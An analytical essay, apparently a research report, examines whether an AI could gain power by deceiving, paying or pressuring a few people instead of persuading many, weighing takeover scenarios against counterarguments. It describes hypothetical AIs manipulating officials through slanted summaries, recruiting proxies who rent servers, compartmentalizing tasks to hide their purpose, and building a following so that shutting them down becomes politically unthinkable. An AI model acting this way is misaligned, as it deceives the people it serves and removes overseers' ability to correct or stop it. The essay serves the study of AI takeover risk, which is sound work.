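# Whether an AI Could Gain Power Through a Few Compliant People Instead of Mass Persuasion

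## The question, and why a few people might matter more than many

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much power a system could gain by communicating with people. Some worry about a system that pursues goals its makers never intended, others about a person who uses a capable system to do harm. Sceptics answer that the power would be small in either case, because most people are hard to persuade. One reply is that such a system might need only a few people who do what it asks, such as an employee it has fooled, a stranger it pays, or a pensioner who sends it money.

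Two events five days apart in the autumn of 2026 show how much the number of people who must be persuaded can differ. About 124.3 million Americans voted in the midterm elections on November 3, according to a preliminary University of Florida estimate cited by the League of Women Voters (2026). King (2026), in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, reported provisional national shares of 56.1 percent for Democrats and 42.4 percent for Republicans. To erase that lead, someone would have had to move roughly 8.5 million voters from the Democrats to the Republicans. Control of Congress depends on individual seats, so fewer switches in the right places could have changed the outcome, but it would still have taken far more than a handful.

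On October 29, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance after tricking or hacking only a few people who worked there. Roberts (2026) reports in *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* that they led one engineer through a series of fake job interviews until he downloaded an "assignment" that let them into the company's systems. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a colleague had given them another way in by installing a tampered program in June, and the intruders later took over the machines of two more developers.

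The two cases differ in leverage, meaning how much money, access or control one person's compliance yields. A voter who changes sides shifts the margin by two votes in 124 million, while an engineer with the right permissions can give access to billions of dollars.

### The persuasion ceiling

The sceptical case rests on a persuasion ceiling, a proposed limit on how far any persuader, however intelligent, can influence people through communication. People come to an argument with their opinions largely formed, distrust strangers, and ignore most of what reaches them. When their views do change, they tend to change back. If this is right, extra intelligence helps a persuader little, and a machine much cleverer than any human might have no more social power than a good campaign manager.

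The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a careful version of this in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks, because at many others chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. Their two examples of such tasks are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because subjects in tests of AI persuasion usually give up very little, at most donating a small bonus to charity.

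Experiments give the argument some support, though less than they once did. Bocconi University reported that a team including its researcher Paul Röttger found in March 2025 that one AI-written message moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points on average, and that larger models did little better than smaller ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later reported that AI beat championship debaters, which weakens the view that the best humans are already near the limit of persuasion. However, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months.

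Another sceptical argument is that intelligence and power are different things. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a conversation in which someone defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Another person replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be the most intelligent people in the world. Few people imagine a superintelligence as a more intelligent version of Trump, so much of what makes people powerful must be something other than reasoning ability, with office, allies and timing the obvious candidates.

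Most of this evidence concerns averages across populations, but an average shift of a few points is compatible with a small minority who will comply with a given request. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes the sort of plot people have in mind, in which a villain that cannot act physically uses persuasion, bribery and blackmail on people in positions of trust. The plot can work even if most of them refuse, as long as enough comply. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to an AI seeking power, which could back a "portfolio of human proxies" and put more effort behind the ones who make progress. The essay questions whether the AI would need "vast hordes, at first".

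"A few people" can mean any few members of a large group, or it can mean specific individuals. If an intruder needs any one of ten thousand employees to open a file, 9,999 refusals may not matter. But when a plan needs a particular person, such as the head of a company, that person's resistance matters a great deal because there is nobody else to try. The counterpoint is much stronger in the first case, and its supporters do not always say which case they are describing.

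Refusals can also make later attempts harder. An employee who sees through a fake recruiter can warn the security team, whereas a voter who laughs at a campaign advertisement does the campaign almost no harm. An attacker's prospects therefore depend on both the compliance rate, the share of people approached who comply with a particular request, and the reporting rate, the share who alert someone able to stop the attempt. The famous case is the one that worked, and Roberts reports that Binance says it stopped 57 other hacking attempts linked to North Korea in 2026.

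### Doing without believing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating compliance and attitude change as the same thing, though psychologists have long separated them. *Social Influence*, a review by Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), defines compliance as acquiescence to a request, which may be explicit, as when someone collects for a charity door to door, or indirect, as in a political advertisement. This report uses compliance to mean doing the requested act, whether or not one's beliefs have changed.

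People's actions don't always match their beliefs. A smoker can agree that cigarettes kill and still light another one. People also follow orders they disagree with. In the best-known case, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, a man in a lab coat told volunteers to give another person what they took to be electric shocks, and many kept giving them. Cialdini and Goldstein describe Milgram's participants as emotionally and attitudinally opposed to their orders.

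A commenter under *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong post, argues that nobody has to be convinced that an act is good "if all you want is for them to do it". The commenter then treats it as obvious that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion. That is too quick, because people turn down requests as well as arguments, and they may also stall, ask a colleague, or find that the system blocks the action. The distinction between convincing people and getting them to act establishes only that evidence that opinions barely move does not by itself show that few people will comply with a well-chosen request.

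Deception falls between the two. Someone who gives a password to a fake technician has come to believe that the caller works in the IT department. But that belief is small, fits what the person expects of an ordinary working day, and doesn't change their politics or values. Deception also complicates the prediction about self-interest. The Binance engineer did what any candidate who wants a job does, and the result was ruinous for his employer and probably for himself. The hackers persuaded him to act against his self-interest if we judge by the result, but not if we judge by what he knew. If Narayanan and Kapoor mean self-interest in the second sense, their prediction could be entirely right and still not apply to most fraud.

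Organizations also cannot simply train their staff not to comply. Cialdini and Goldstein point out that most organizations would stop working efficiently without deference to authority. Impostors can exploit that deference by posing as authorities, and people are poor judges of their own vulnerability to them. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Social Influence* page recommends their review because it helps explain how fraud succeeds.

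### How people come to comply, and what they supply

People comply for many reasons, but four routes cover most of the cases that matter here.

Deception works by giving someone a false picture of what they are doing. A householder lets in a man wearing a gas company jacket who has never worked there. Payment can work without deception. A teenager carries boxes to a van for twenty dollars and doesn't ask what is in them. With attachment, someone complies because of the relationship, as when a woman lends her brother money she does not expect to see again. Under pressure, someone complies because refusing would have bad consequences for them. A clerk backdates a form because the manager is standing at the desk and the rent is due.

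Real cases mix these routes. A romance fraudster builds an attachment on a deception and may add pressure later, once the victim has something to hide. This matters for the ceiling argument because the routes have different limits. Better arguments do little to sway someone who simply wants the twenty dollars. A sceptic who shows that AI isn't unusually good at arguing has therefore said little about payment, which is limited by the budget and by the chance that the person takes the money and calls the police.

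People can be grouped into three roles by what they supply, whatever their reasons. Victims supply money. Insiders, who have legitimate access to an organization, supply that access, and may do so willingly, for a bribe or without knowing it. Accomplices supply physical action, which software most obviously lacks, such as carrying a package or going to a bank counter with an identity card. An unwitting accomplice carries out part of a plan without knowing what the plan is. Any route, such as bribery or deception, can lead to any role, so a bribed insider and a deceived one may provide the same access, though only the bribed one knows there is something to confess.

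Three terms from the study of crime recur throughout this report. Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving the people who run it instead of defeating its software. Phishing is a common form of it, in which a message poses as legitimate to get someone to click, give up a password or install something. The story the message uses is called the lure. A money mule moves criminal money through their own accounts, knowingly or not. Some mules think they have found a job processing payments from home. Mules are accomplices because they contribute a real name and a real bank account.

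### How much power is that?

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". This definition is sensible, but it covers both a pickpocket and a dictator, so it is too broad for an argument about AI taking control. The ladder below orders kinds of power roughly by how hard they are for everyone else to undo.

| Rung | What it means | How others can take it back |
|---|---|---|
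| Money | Funds to spend | Banks and exchanges freeze accounts; police trace payments |
| Access | Entry to accounts, computers or buildings that belong to someone else | The owner resets passwords and changes locks |
| Disruption | The ability to stop a company, hospital or public service from working | Staff repair the damage and restore from backups |
| Control of an institution | A lasting say over its budget, staff and decisions | Boards, courts and regulators intervene; staff refuse or resign |
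| Control of a state | Command of government, police and army | Elections, revolts, coups, foreign governments |
| Decisive power | Control that the rest of society can no longer reverse | Nobody can |

Events need not follow the order of the table. The Binance thieves gained access first and used it to get the money. One step also does not automatically lead to the next. Money can buy access, for instance through a bribe, and access can be used to cause disruption, but shutting down a hospital does not put anyone in charge of it. Controlling an institution is a different kind of task from disrupting it, because control has to be maintained in full view of people who want to end it.

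Whether "a few people" means any few or a particular few depends on how much power the AI seeks. For small gains, almost any victim or any employee with the right password will do. Larger gains tend to require particular people, who have advisers, rivals and a good deal to lose. *Slightly super persuasion will do* accepts this and starts with the heads of AI companies, whose products write code that runs almost everywhere and talk with close to a billion people. It also argues that a dictator's control of a state would be enough for the last step, since a dictator can order the building of whatever an AI would need to manage without humans. The essay also reports a friend's objection that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice a new trick and adapt to it.

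Cases of phishing, help-desk intrusion, fraud and state-backed theft can each be placed on this ladder at the highest rung the perpetrators reached, with a note of how long they stayed there. Humans carried out nearly all of them, and their successes show that getting people to comply did not require superhuman persuasion. But the perpetrators also had bodies and, in North Korea's case, a government to shelter them. An AI would have to find substitutes for both.

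## The case that a few compliant people are enough

The usual answer to the objection that an AI has no body is that it could get people to act for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of AI, made this argument in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He imagined an AI that could reach the world only through the internet and needed someone to do laboratory work. It would look for one person it could get to do the work through payment, blackmail or deception, and that person wouldn't have to know what the work was for.

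The AI would not need its helper for long. In the scenario, the helper's work leads to molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and the AI can then act on the physical world without human help. Yudkowsky presented this only as the best route he could think of, and allowed that a smarter mind might find another. But nearly all the AI's power in this scenario comes from the machinery. Finding one greedy or gullible person among billions is the easy part, and if the machinery is impossible, that person provides only a few hours of lab work. Later versions of the argument assume less about technology, so they rely more on what the human helpers do or on the number of AIs.

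In the same chapter, Yudkowsky responds to the claim that intelligence and power are different things. He complains that the word "intelligence" makes people picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, although charm and political sense are also products of thinking: "Social skills reside in the brain, not the liver." This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines an AI as a chess champion who can't hold a conversation. But it doesn't address the persuasion ceiling, which is mainly a claim about listeners and could hold however skilled the speaker is.

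### Hundreds of millions of copies and a few leases

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also assumes an AI far more capable than any person. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) summarises the book's list of "cognitive superpowers". Such an AI can manipulate human psychology, break into software across the world, and quickly make a fortune for itself or its human allies. It can also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. The reporting rate hardly matters if the AI can plan that well, but a sceptic has no reason to assume that it can.

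Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the danger remains even if AI has no superpowers. Suppose an AI can do what a remote worker can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. On his assumptions, training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, so the computing used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever built the system could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each. By his estimate, that equals 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

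People can switch off the servers that AI copies run on, but human allies would help the AIs get around this. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit allies by deception, by blackmail, or by sincerely offering them better treatment later, on the grounds that "We're probably going to end up in charge somehow". The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would find it hard to spot a threat. Even in a world that had cautiously kept AI to a few machines, one escaped system could recruit a handful of people, and from the outside their operation might look like a small investment firm renting computers.

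Signing a lease is a much smaller favour than joining a coup, and plenty of honest people would do it for a client they had met only by email. But in this version the human allies mostly keep the AIs running, and the power comes from hundreds of millions of AI copies that all coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason". Karnofsky assumes this coordination for the sake of argument and leaves its defence to other essays. A rented building full of servers would be worth much less if some of the copies worked for the people hunting the others.

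Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask its users for help. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. As more recent evidence, they cite the reaction when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users. The number of users who demanded it back surprised some of the company's researchers, though the model had not tried to gather supporters. The supplement also mentions a language model that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

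Complaining online and turning up for a parade take little effort and carry little risk, so neither incident is much evidence of what people would do for an AI at real risk to themselves. The crime bosses are a closer match, since their followers broke the law for them. However, a boss usually arrives in prison with a gang already in place and a reputation for punishing disloyalty. *Memetic Judo #2*, a list of ways an AI could act without a body, credits Karl von Wendt with the remark that a dictator could not invade another country on his own either. That is true, but the comparison has the same problem. Each of the dictator's officers obeys partly because he expects the others to, and a newcomer can't rely on that at first.

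It is easier to see how an AI could hire strangers. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, a website where people list their skills and location so that AI agents can find them, give them physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke, but its founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. Nobody knows how many of those users would agree to anything dubious.

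### Starting with the people in charge

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI somewhat better at politics than people are could put human proxies in charge of a country, without nanotechnology or an army of copies of itself. As evidence, it cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte, who each took charge of a country without an AI's help.

One objection is that other people limit what even dictators can do. The author replies that Stalin still got his atomic bomb, and that AI surveillance would make it easier for future dictators to check that subordinates obey. Another objection is that successful dictators were lucky. Lenin did fail for years until a war gave him his chance, but an AI could also keep trying through years of failure. The author also points out that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans long before carrying them out. Deliberate ambition on that scale is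 rare in the population but much more common among dictators, so it must have helped.

Ruthless planning surely helped dictators gain power, but that proves little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in a thousand is a ruthless political planner, half of all dictators are, and one person in ten million becomes a dictator. A planner is then 500 times as likely as the average person to become a dictator, but the chance is still only one in 20,000. An AI whose proxies had those odds would need about 14,000 of them for an even chance that one succeeded. Even that figure assumes the proxies' chances are independent, but proxies in the same country would be competing for one job, and if one were exposed, people would become suspicious of the rest. Using many proxies works only if the AI improves each one's odds enormously, and we can't learn whether it would from the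 careers of dictators who had no AI.

The post suggests that an AI could take a shortcut by first winning over the heads of AI companies, whose products could carry hidden spyware. It predicts that they would be easier to win over than most people, because their industry selects for those who expect AI to turn out well and because people favour what they have helped to make. This prediction is based mostly on a reading of the executives' characters. But few people have heard more warnings about manipulative AI than these executives, and a chief executive who wanted to ship a tampered product would still need engineers to go along with it or fail to notice.

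As evidence that AI systems can already win people over, the post cites "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which conversations with a chatbot feed people's delusions. Some of these people wreck their lives and get only a feeling of historic importance in return. The author concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect other people too.

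A commenter imagines a more capable following of engineers, security experts and perhaps criminals. The commenter thinks five people with different skills who trusted one another through the AI "would be a force to be reckoned with". But the commenter adds that the people seen professing love for a chatbot have mostly been older women, while the useful recruits would tend to be young professional men, who seem surprisingly resistant.

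Any argument that relies on a susceptible minority has a problem, because those people must also be useful to the AI. If one person in a thousand would comply with some serious request, one in a thousand has the access it requires, and the two traits are unrelated, then one person in a million has both, which is still about 8,000 people worldwide. There will be fewer if people with access are more careful than average.

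### Deference and devotion

An AI might not have to win anyone over in the usual sense. Suppose a government minister has used the same AI assistant for two years. It has been right about the budget, drafts her letters, and summarizes a forty-page report in one page before each meeting. She follows its advice for the same reason people follow a good accountant's. She also learns much of what her human advisers think from its summaries. It could weaken her trust in one of them by leaving his best arguments out of a summary.

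The minister defers to the AI because it is competent, which is still compliance, though "persuasion" seems the wrong word for it. Ministers have always had advisers with their own agendas, and democracies have survived them. But a human adviser usually advises only a few people, who do most of their own thinking, whereas one AI model could advise thousands of officials and do much of their thinking for them. That reach would also be a weakness, because if one official caught the model in a deliberate lie, the others would have reason to stop trusting it.

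*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another LessWrong post, accepts that many people are susceptible but doubts that winning over a handful would be enough. It imagines an AI that runs in one large data centre and can't move elsewhere without losing much of its ability, so anyone who can shut the centre down is a threat to it. If the AI tried to win over a small circle inside the company that runs it, the post argues, the company might split unless all the important people came round at almost the same moment, and even then an alarmed government or public could step in. It argues that the AI would do better to build a movement so large that shutting the AI down became politically unthinkable.

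Members of the movement would believe different things. The author borrows from the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that some writers hid a second meaning for careful readers, and imagines a message with three layers. Believers take it as a religion, more sceptical followers treat the religion as a metaphor for a profitable partnership with the machine, and opportunists understand it to mean "You can't win—so help us and join the ride". The opportunists have a strong incentive to keep the believers believing. This is a plausible account of how movements hold together, so true believers can be a minority even among the AI's supporters.

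The post calls the scenario very uncertain. It requires a long period in which AI can sway opinion but can't safely seize anything by force. It also works best if there is only one such AI, since among many at least one would probably try something quicker. On a ten-point scale where ten most favours the threat, the post gives that condition a two. It gives AI's influence over people and its capacity for long-term planning a three each, although AI agents now handle much longer tasks than they did when the post was written. A movement also requires some mass persuasion, so the ceiling on persuasion is a bigger obstacle here than in the case of one bribed employee.

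### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) looked to the sixteenth century for evidence that a small group can win through other people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, when the Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, faced a revolt there, and fled with heavy losses to Tlaxcala, a city whose people were already thinking of rebelling. When he returned for the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so at most about one in eighty of his soldiers was Spanish.

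Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He came to a meeting with the emperor promising peace and captured him there, and the Spanish later ruled through puppets. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. Like Pizarro, he depended on local allies.

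Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the invaders were also better at diplomacy, because they had practice. They knew how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. An AI takeover might therefore begin as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the advisers in charge of the winning side.

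He warns that he is not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI. After readers pointed out how much disease had helped the Spanish, he added that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later read three long histories and withdrew that concession. His cases leave room for doubt about the withdrawal, because both of the men who conquered empires had the help of an epidemic. Afonso succeeded without plague, but he wanted ports, not whole empires.

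An AI's position would differ from the conquistadors' in other ways. They could fight and physically hold a hostage. Kokotajlo notes that claiming to represent a powerful state may have got Cortés and Pizarro their audiences with emperors. Their opponents had never dealt with anyone like them, whereas governments today have had years of warnings about AI and will have AI systems of their own. Cortés also had many allies, whole armies with their own grievances, fighting an enemy they had chosen. He did not have to persuade each soldier, though, because the rulers of Tlaxcala brought their warriors with them. The conquests are therefore better evidence that an AI could gain power by winning over the leaders of existing groups than that it could do so by recruiting scattered individuals who don't know whom they serve.

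### The case in five premises

The versions differ in how many people they need and what those people do, but the general case comes down to five premises.

1. In a large population, some people will comply. For small requests hardly anyone denies this. The disagreement is over how many would do something costly or criminal.

2. An AI can find them cheaply. The cost includes any alarm raised by those who refuse. A directory of willing workers lowers the cost for ordinary errands, but no such directory exists for people who would betray an employer.

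3. Some of them hold positions that matter, or can reach them. A head of government who used AI to stage a coup would satisfy this premise alone. Otherwise the AI needs people who are both susceptible and well placed, or has to help susceptible people rise.

4. The AI can divide a task so that helpers need not understand it, which is known as compartmentalization. Yudkowsky's laboratory helper depends on this completely, and so does a landlord who thinks his tenant is an investment firm. Willing allies can do without it, but they know enough to give the AI away.

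5. It can reinvest what it gains faster than defenders react. Money from the first victims pays for accomplices, whose access brings in more money, and this has to continue while banks, police and rival AI systems try to stop it. Cortés lost the capital and rebuilt his forces before the Aztecs could finish him off. People who reply that society adapts to new threats are mostly denying this premise.

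## The case that a few compliant people do not add up to power

A sceptic can accept that thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 after tricking or hacking a few of its staff, and still doubt that an AI could take over a country, or even a company, in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument is wrong to start from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* they write that intelligence is poorly defined, especially in comparisons between species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They would rather ask about power, and how technology has changed how much of it humanity has. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank holds every large transfer for a day, a thief's transfer is held however clever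 the thief is.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It points out that size is also hard to define across species, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The group sees no reason for persuasion to reach its limit at the human level, since someone who had only ever seen one village could not have predicted a persuader like Ronald Reagan. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology never fixed the human level, because people become more capable as their tools improve, and their tools now include AI.

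The jumbo jet example answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't address the bank's rule. Still, people run the bank, and a persuasive enough AI might talk a manager into waiving the rule. Limits outside the AI work only as long as the people in charge enforce them, so the dispute again depends on what people will agree to.

### Small favours and grave ones

That some people comply with a small request says little about whether anyone would comply with a grave one.

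The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), rejects the idea that people are generally gullible. He attributes belief in wild rumours and quacks to faults in mental mechanisms that otherwise work well. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that communication survives evolution only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, on average. If speakers had mostly misled their listeners, the listeners would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to where something is, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other. Humans accept vastly more information from one another, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check what they hear and who is telling them. He calls this "open vigilance".

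If he is right, people should check a request more carefully when complying could get them fired or jailed. Experiments on AI persuasion rarely test requests like these. In a test with real money, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers, paid £140 an hour, at raising donations to Save the Children. But most people already approve of giving to a children's charity, so the result doesn't show that the same AI would be three times as good as a human criminal at getting a technician to sabotage a power station.

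*Book Review*, a post about Mercier's book on the blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discriminating about what they believe but doubts his further claim that this vigilance makes deception relatively rare and unsuccessful. Even if he is right, an AI that needs only one technician could still succeed by finding one whose vigilance fails.

Deception also changes what people think they are being asked to do. An accounts clerk who pays a forged invoice thinks she is doing something she does forty times a week, so she checks it as she would any other invoice. The objection is therefore strongest against bribery and open recruitment, where people know roughly what they are agreeing to. Even there it has exceptions, such as Milgram's volunteers, although they had an authority in the room with them and an AI's recruits would not.

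### What a refusal can cost

Sending another message costs an AI almost nothing, but every person who receives one might report it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2 percent of the people an AI approaches in a company comply, 8 percent report it, and the rest do nothing. The AI approaches them one at a time, and the first report ends the attempt. People who do nothing don't affect the outcome, so the chance that someone complies before anyone reports is 2 in 10, or one in five. If the plan needs three people in that company, the chance is one in five cubed, or one in 125. If only 2 percent reported the AI, the chances would be one in two for one person and one in eight for three. Under these assumptions, a bigger company doesn't help the AI, because the number of people who would report it grows in proportion to the number who would comply.

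This arithmetic may not hold for real attempts. An AI could approach many people at once, and a report helps only if somebody reads it and acts before the damage is done. The AI could also spread its attempts across a thousand unrelated companies, where a warning at one may never reach the others. Spreading out works if any company will do, but not if the plan needs three people at the same one.

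People are also more willing to report some things than others. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that someone who sees their boss shredding documents will tend to keep quiet out of fear for their job. He was explaining why people who shout about conspiracies seldom have first-hand evidence of one, but his remark also gives reason to doubt that somebody will always raise the alarm. An employee risks nothing by forwarding a stranger's odd email to the security team, but may risk a good deal by questioning an odd instruction from a director. An AI that had already won over the director would therefore face far fewer reports.

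### The wrong people

The people an AI could most easily influence seldom have access to important systems. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning may follow almost any instruction it gives, but probably can't get into a bank's payment system. Organizations tend to vet and train staff who have that access, and often require a second person to approve their actions.

People in important jobs are also short of time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long conversations full of information shift political attitudes the most, but noted that it is unclear how many people would sit through one outside a survey. Conversations in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few finance directors would give a stranger that long to argue for breaking the rules.

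An AI posing as a human colleague would also have to write at human speed and length to avoid giving itself away, which would make it less persuasive. In the same research, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. An AI in disguise would therefore lose much of its advantage over people, though it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

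The evidence that well-informed people resist AI persuasion better is too weak to support the objection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is real but small, and it concerns opinions about policy, so it is of little use in predicting whether a systems administrator would hand over a password.

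People who are too busy for an argument can also still be reached. The engineer in the 2026 Binance theft had valuable access and still sat through a series of fake interviews because he thought they might lead to a job.

### One act is not loyalty

A weakness of compartmentalization is that helpers who don't know about the plan aren't loyal to it. A landlord who believes he has let a warehouse to an investment firm will accept the rent every month, but he won't lie to the police about what is inside, and he may well call them himself once he learns the truth.

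A long project requires people to stay loyal in a way that a single theft does not. Suppose an AI depends on ten people, each with a 95 percent chance of staying cooperative through any given month. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten are still cooperating after a year is about one in 500. An AI could keep replacements ready, but each recruit is another person who might reveal the project.

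Some things an AI might want would take much longer than a year to build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and factories for advanced computer chips cost billions of dollars and take years to build. A superintelligence might design things faster, and good planning would prevent some mistakes, but workers would still have to make the parts, test them and start again when they failed. It is therefore doubtful that such work could be cut to weeks, as takeover stories often assume. A handful of people hired online couldn't do this work, and it would be hard to hide the project's purpose from a workforce large enough to do it.

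Leaders who held on to large followings, such as Napoleon, had a physical presence and victories that people could see. A commenter under *Slightly super persuasion will do* makes a similar point about the cult leader Charles Manson, who controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. Another commenter suggests that an AI could persuade a charismatic human to help. That person would supply the physical presence, but the followers would be loyal to him, and the AI would lose all of them at once if he changed his mind. Many advisers in history ruled through a monarch for years, but monarchs eventually got rid of many such advisers.

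Money can partly replace loyalty. Most people work without loving their employer, and people who asked few questions might work for years for an AI that paid well and on time. But the AI would have to keep paying them, and if a court froze its accounts, it would lose most of its staff.

### A society that pushes back

*Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a friend's objection that "there is mostly an efficient market for power, and the world is reactive". In an efficient financial market there are no easy bargains, because other traders have already bought them. By the same reasoning, if a simple trick could win control of a country, ambitious people would have used it long ago and their rivals would have learned to stop it. The friend adds that an intruder can take over a computer suddenly, whereas people in a society respond even to strange events they can't explain.

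The post accepts that something like this market has existed, but replies that the market "has not been robust to political geniuses during trying times". An AI would not have to wait for trying times, since people can destabilize a stable country on purpose, and much of Lenin's writing is advice on how to do it. The author expects AI to cause a crisis in any case, perhaps through unemployment.

This reply shows that the market sometimes fails, but the author needs to show more than that. Stock markets crash now and then, and very few people get rich from knowing it. The dictators' rivals also couldn't hire a political genius whenever they wanted one, whereas an AI's rivals could consult another AI. One commenter expects that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power and power will be more evenly spread. The commenter admits that a few owners of the most expensive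 machines might concentrate it instead.

How fast society reacts matters as much as whether it does, and here the comparison with software partly weakens the sceptic's case. Engineers can repair a flaw on a million computers overnight, but nobody can do that with a million people, and an old trick can still work on a new employee. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences against phishing that mostly avoid this problem by not relying on people's judgement. They list email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and operating systems that refuse unauthorized access, with user training last.

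AI Futures Project thinks such measures will fail against a superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. In the joke, a good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. That is a fair warning about break-ins, but intelligence agencies have infiltrated many governments and companies and ended up running very few of them.

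*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that people could also respond to highly persuasive AI by becoming more stubborn and more sceptical of all arguments. They might then ignore good advice from AI too, which would be a serious loss. And scepticism about arguments would not help the clerk with the forged invoice, because no one used an argument to persuade her.

Pushing back against an AI can also cause harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper about what to do if an AI escapes human control, notes that containing it could mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure. The paper therefore calls for two kinds of resilience. One would keep incidents below the point from which society could not recover, and the other would make the harm from the response survivable. Without the second kind, officials might hesitate for days before switching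 off data centres that hospitals and banks also use, which would give the AI more time to evade containment.

### Theft without control

A possible middle view is that a few compliant people are enough for theft, disruption and funding, but not for control of an institution or a state, because the objections matter much more for control. A thief needs one person to comply once. If that person regrets it the next morning, or the industry changes its rules within a month, the money is already gone. Someone who wants to run a ministry needs particular people to keep complying for years, in front of others who want the job.

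The middle view also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power, since an AI could be very good at getting what it asks for and still be unable to govern. But the view needs some explanation of why an AI couldn't use the first ability to gain the second. The best explanation is probably that each step towards governing takes longer and involves more people, which gives reports, defections and new defences more time to work.

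The last steps to power might be hard. In a discussion under *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one reader asks what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed humans to run civilization. Another answers that it would convince everyone that AI is safe, speed up the introduction of robots that can replace people, and then take over. Under this plan, the AI would still need mass persuasion, because the first step is to convince everyone.

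An AI in this position might also hesitate to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces much more complicated trade-offs. For example, an AI that could steal a billion dollars but couldn't keep control of a government might lose more from being noticed than it gained from the money.

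The middle view could be too reassuring in two ways. First, it assumes that power has to come from people. If a few human allies can rent enough servers for millions of AI copies, as Karnofsky imagines, the copies could do most of the work that loyal followers would otherwise do. Second, disruption can be permanent. Someone who unknowingly helped make a biological weapon would not put an AI in charge of anything, but the deaths could not be reversed.

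The table sets each premise against its objection and gives the kind of evidence that would help to decide between them.

| Premise | Objection | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Some people will comply, even with serious requests | Agreeing to a small request doesn't predict agreeing to a grave one | How compliance rates change as the same kind of request becomes more costly or more plainly criminal |
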